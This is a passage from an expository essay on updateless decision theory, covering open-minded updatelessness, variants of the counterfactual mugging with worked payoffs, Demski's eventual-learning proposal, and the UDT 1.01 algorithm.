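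An opponent can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. A normal opponent who foresees that she will settle on 20 per cent can dare on purpose to give her the idea. She then swerves and loses 1, although a closed-minded Alice would have made the same opponent swerve. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would expose it to this trick. That agent always dares here, and by its own revised beliefs it loses 2 on average. In general, no agent can be both optimal by its revised starting point and safe from the trick, and Macé and colleagues prefer optimality.

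In the forum discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter argued that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual version of the game. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. They disagree because they count different opponents. Alice loses 1 by being open-minded against an opponent she knows to be normal, but she gains 1 in expectation over all the opponents she now thinks she might have met.

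Much depends on the probability Alice gives the new possibility, and Macé and colleagues don't specify how she should choose it. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the old possibilities in the same proportions. If Alice had thought normal drivers three times as likely as distracted ones, and she now gives crazy drivers 20 per cent, normal drivers get 60 per cent and distracted drivers get 20. Critics object that the new idea may itself be evidence about the old ones. For example, learning that some drivers are crazy might make Alice think that fewer are distracted.

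Adding hypotheses partway through can also weaken the guarantees of ordinary learning. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework of open-minded Bayesianism, an agent can take up new statistical hypotheses as it learns. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show that this framework loses the classical guarantee that the agent's beliefs will merge with the true hypothesis. They offer a forward-looking version that preserves a form of it. A designer who allows a successor to revise its starting point therefore has to check that its beliefs will still converge to the truth.

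An open-minded agent might also want to close its own mind. According to Macé and colleagues, it would do so only if at least one of three things were true:

- staying open-minded takes more computation,
- the agent expects that it might come to hold beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or
- others treat it differently, perhaps because they can simulate a closed-minded agent more easily.

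The third condition often holds where commitment is advantageous, so an agent in a commitment race may abandon its open-mindedness when a mistake would do the most harm.

Open-mindedness in this sense does not stop the payments in the repeated mugging. The agent knew from the beginning that the coin could land either way, so it never becomes aware of anything new.

### A selector that goes on learning

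The Alignment Forum's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the term more broadly, for any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. The version Demski defends is closer to this broader sense. He considers a condition called *eventual learning*, under which an agent at time *t* chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at an earlier time *f*(*t*). The delay may grow, but *f*(*t*) must keep increasing without limit, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account.

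Soto describes much the same arrangement, in which a small agent recommends policies to a large one. The small agent also learns, but far more slowly. Its recommendation stays in force for a long time and then changes. He thinks any problem this leaves unsolved is unsolvable in principle.

Suppose Omega repeats the mugging every week with the same digit of π, and the agent's beliefs first settle the digit at stage 20. If *f* is the square root of the number of weeks, the agent stops paying after about 400 weeks and has lost about $4,000. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, it keeps paying for about a million weeks. Either way the loss is finite, whereas a fully updateless agent would pay forever.

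But the agent's preferences are no longer consistent over time. Early on, it wanted the payments to continue, and by its standards then, it would have gained from ensuring they did. Demski raises this objection in an imaginary dialogue and answers that people who argue for full updatelessness take the prior for granted. A decision problem comes with a prior that describes it correctly, but a real agent has to start with a broad prior, most of which may be nonsense.

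Demski's critic replies that an agent can't prefer other beliefs to its own, since its own always look the most accurate to it. Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what his are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs.

Suppose the designers of an AI system know exactly what they value, but can narrow down their own prior only to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. They would want the system to find out which candidate is theirs and then use it, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two, especially if acting on P₂ would be disastrous as judged by P₁. Demski concludes that people who are unsure which prior they endorse should not commit themselves to one either.

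This is a strong argument against fixing the first available prior, but it does not identify which revisions are safe. Soto asks why nobody would punish an agent for changing which beliefs it endorses, since others can respond to that change as they can to any other fact. Demski is willing to assume that nobody will, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption is false.

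Demski also sketches a compromise in which the agent pays some of the time. The compromise treats the heads world and the tails world as two parties to a bargain and applies Nash's solution, which maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. Suppose the agent has 500 dollars and Omega will come five times, with the original stakes of 100 and 10,000 dollars. He assumes that each world would have nothing without an agreement.

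| Times the agent pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | 200 | 30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 100 | 40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This result depends on what is assumed to happen if the worlds reach no agreement. If each world could then keep its 500 dollars, the heads world would lose by every payment and agree to none. Demski recognises that a world with nothing to gain has no reason to bargain, and he imagines the payments as part of some larger agreement between possible worlds. He has not worked out what that agreement would be.

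### A mugging with evidence

An agent can sometimes learn without weakening its commitments. Demski and colleagues change the counterfactual mugging so that the coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Omega first shows the agent several demonstration tosses and then makes the toss that determines the payoff. As before, it asks for 10 dollars on heads and pays 100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads.

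In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration tosses. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability *p* of heads is below 10/11, the same threshold as for a digit of π. If all biases are equally likely at first, the probability of another head after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine heads in nine tosses, *p* is exactly 10/11. After ten in ten, *p* is 11/12 and paying has an expected value of about −83 cents, so the agent should refuse.

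In Version B, Omega calculates the total probability that the agent would pay, across all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, and pays 100 dollars with that probability. The agent should now pay even after seeing ten heads in a row.

1. Before any tosses, ten heads out of ten have a probability of 1/11.
2. A policy of paying in that case costs 10 dollars if the next toss is also heads, which comes to 1/11 × 11/12 × 10, or about 83 cents on average.
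3. The same policy raises Omega's chance of paying on tails by 1/11. Since tails has a probability of one half overall, this is worth 1/2 × 1/11 × 100, or about 4.55 dollars.

The same calculation favours paying after any other demonstration, so the agent can ignore the evidence. An updateless agent therefore needs no separate instruction about when to learn. It uses the demonstration tosses only in the version where Omega's own reasoning takes them as given. This agrees with the earlier result in *Doubts about Updatelessness* on facts that a predictor holds fixed.

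Demski and colleagues generalise the example by splitting an expectation into branches, one for each observation *o*:

E[U | φ] = sum over *o* of P(*o* | φ) × E[U | φ, *o*],

where φ states how the agent responds in one of the branches. If φ hardly affects the probabilities of the branches or the expected utility in the others, the agent can choose its response as though it had updated. It ignores what it has learned only when it believes that its response matters elsewhere. Of course, an agent with a bad prior can believe this for bad reasons, as the lizards show.

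If such behaviour carried over to logical uncertainty, it would reduce the harm from an inductor's poor early beliefs, because the agent would act on its later calculations wherever that helped. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an inductor that does very well in this way. Suppose Omega asks for 10 dollars if a digit of π is even, and pays 100 dollars if it is odd, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. If the agent has already worked out that the digit is even, it refuses to pay. If it has worked out that the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying when told that the digit is even, which costs almost nothing because that is very unlikely to happen. Someone who thinks both results equally likely would expect this agent to earn about 50 dollars, 5 more than an agent that always pays.

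The agent earns this only if Omega leaves the agent's calculation unchanged when imagining that the digit is even. If Omega changes the calculation too, the imagined agent finds an even digit and refuses, so the real agent gets nothing. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to define an observation when the agent learns something from its own calculations.

### Planned and unplanned observations

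The forum series on UDT 1.01 distinguishes two kinds of observation. An agent can decide its response to a *plannable observation* in advance, by giving it a line in the policy table. An *unplanned observation* affects what the agent does without having such a line. To fill in the table, the agent needs many estimates, such as how much its conduct in a war would influence the chance of war breaking out. The agent would have chosen differently if an estimate had come out differently, so each estimate is in effect an observation.

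If the agent tried to plan for these estimates as well, even three of them, each rounded to a whole percentage, would split every line of the table into about a million. To choose the best response for each new line, the agent would need further estimates, including some about what it would do if its earlier estimates had been different. The table would not cover those further estimates, so no table can cover everything the agent notices while writing it.

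The series therefore replaces complete updatelessness with a weaker requirement. At each plannable observation, the agent runs an algorithm that responds to its current estimates. The agent should never do worse this way than by committing to an action in advance and ignoring the estimates, since otherwise it would have reason to regret its ability to think.

UDT 1.01 is the algorithm that came out of this requirement. At each plannable observation, it uses the agent's current estimates to shift its choice a little towards the actions that look best for the policy as a whole. The main result is that, whatever mixture of algorithms the agent is using, replacing a small part of it with UDT 1.01 looks at least as good as replacing that part with any other algorithm. If this holds for every mixture, an agent could replace a rival algorithm bit by bit, without expecting to lose anything at any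 step, until it ran only UDT 1.01.

This leaves the policy more open than early policy selection does, because no early stage has to choose the program that will interpret all later beliefs. The agent still relies on its estimates at the time it acts, and the result does not guarantee that they are accurate. The author calls the assumptions behind the result concerningly strong. A logical inductor would be the natural source of the estimates, but the author tried to use one directly and could not get it to work.
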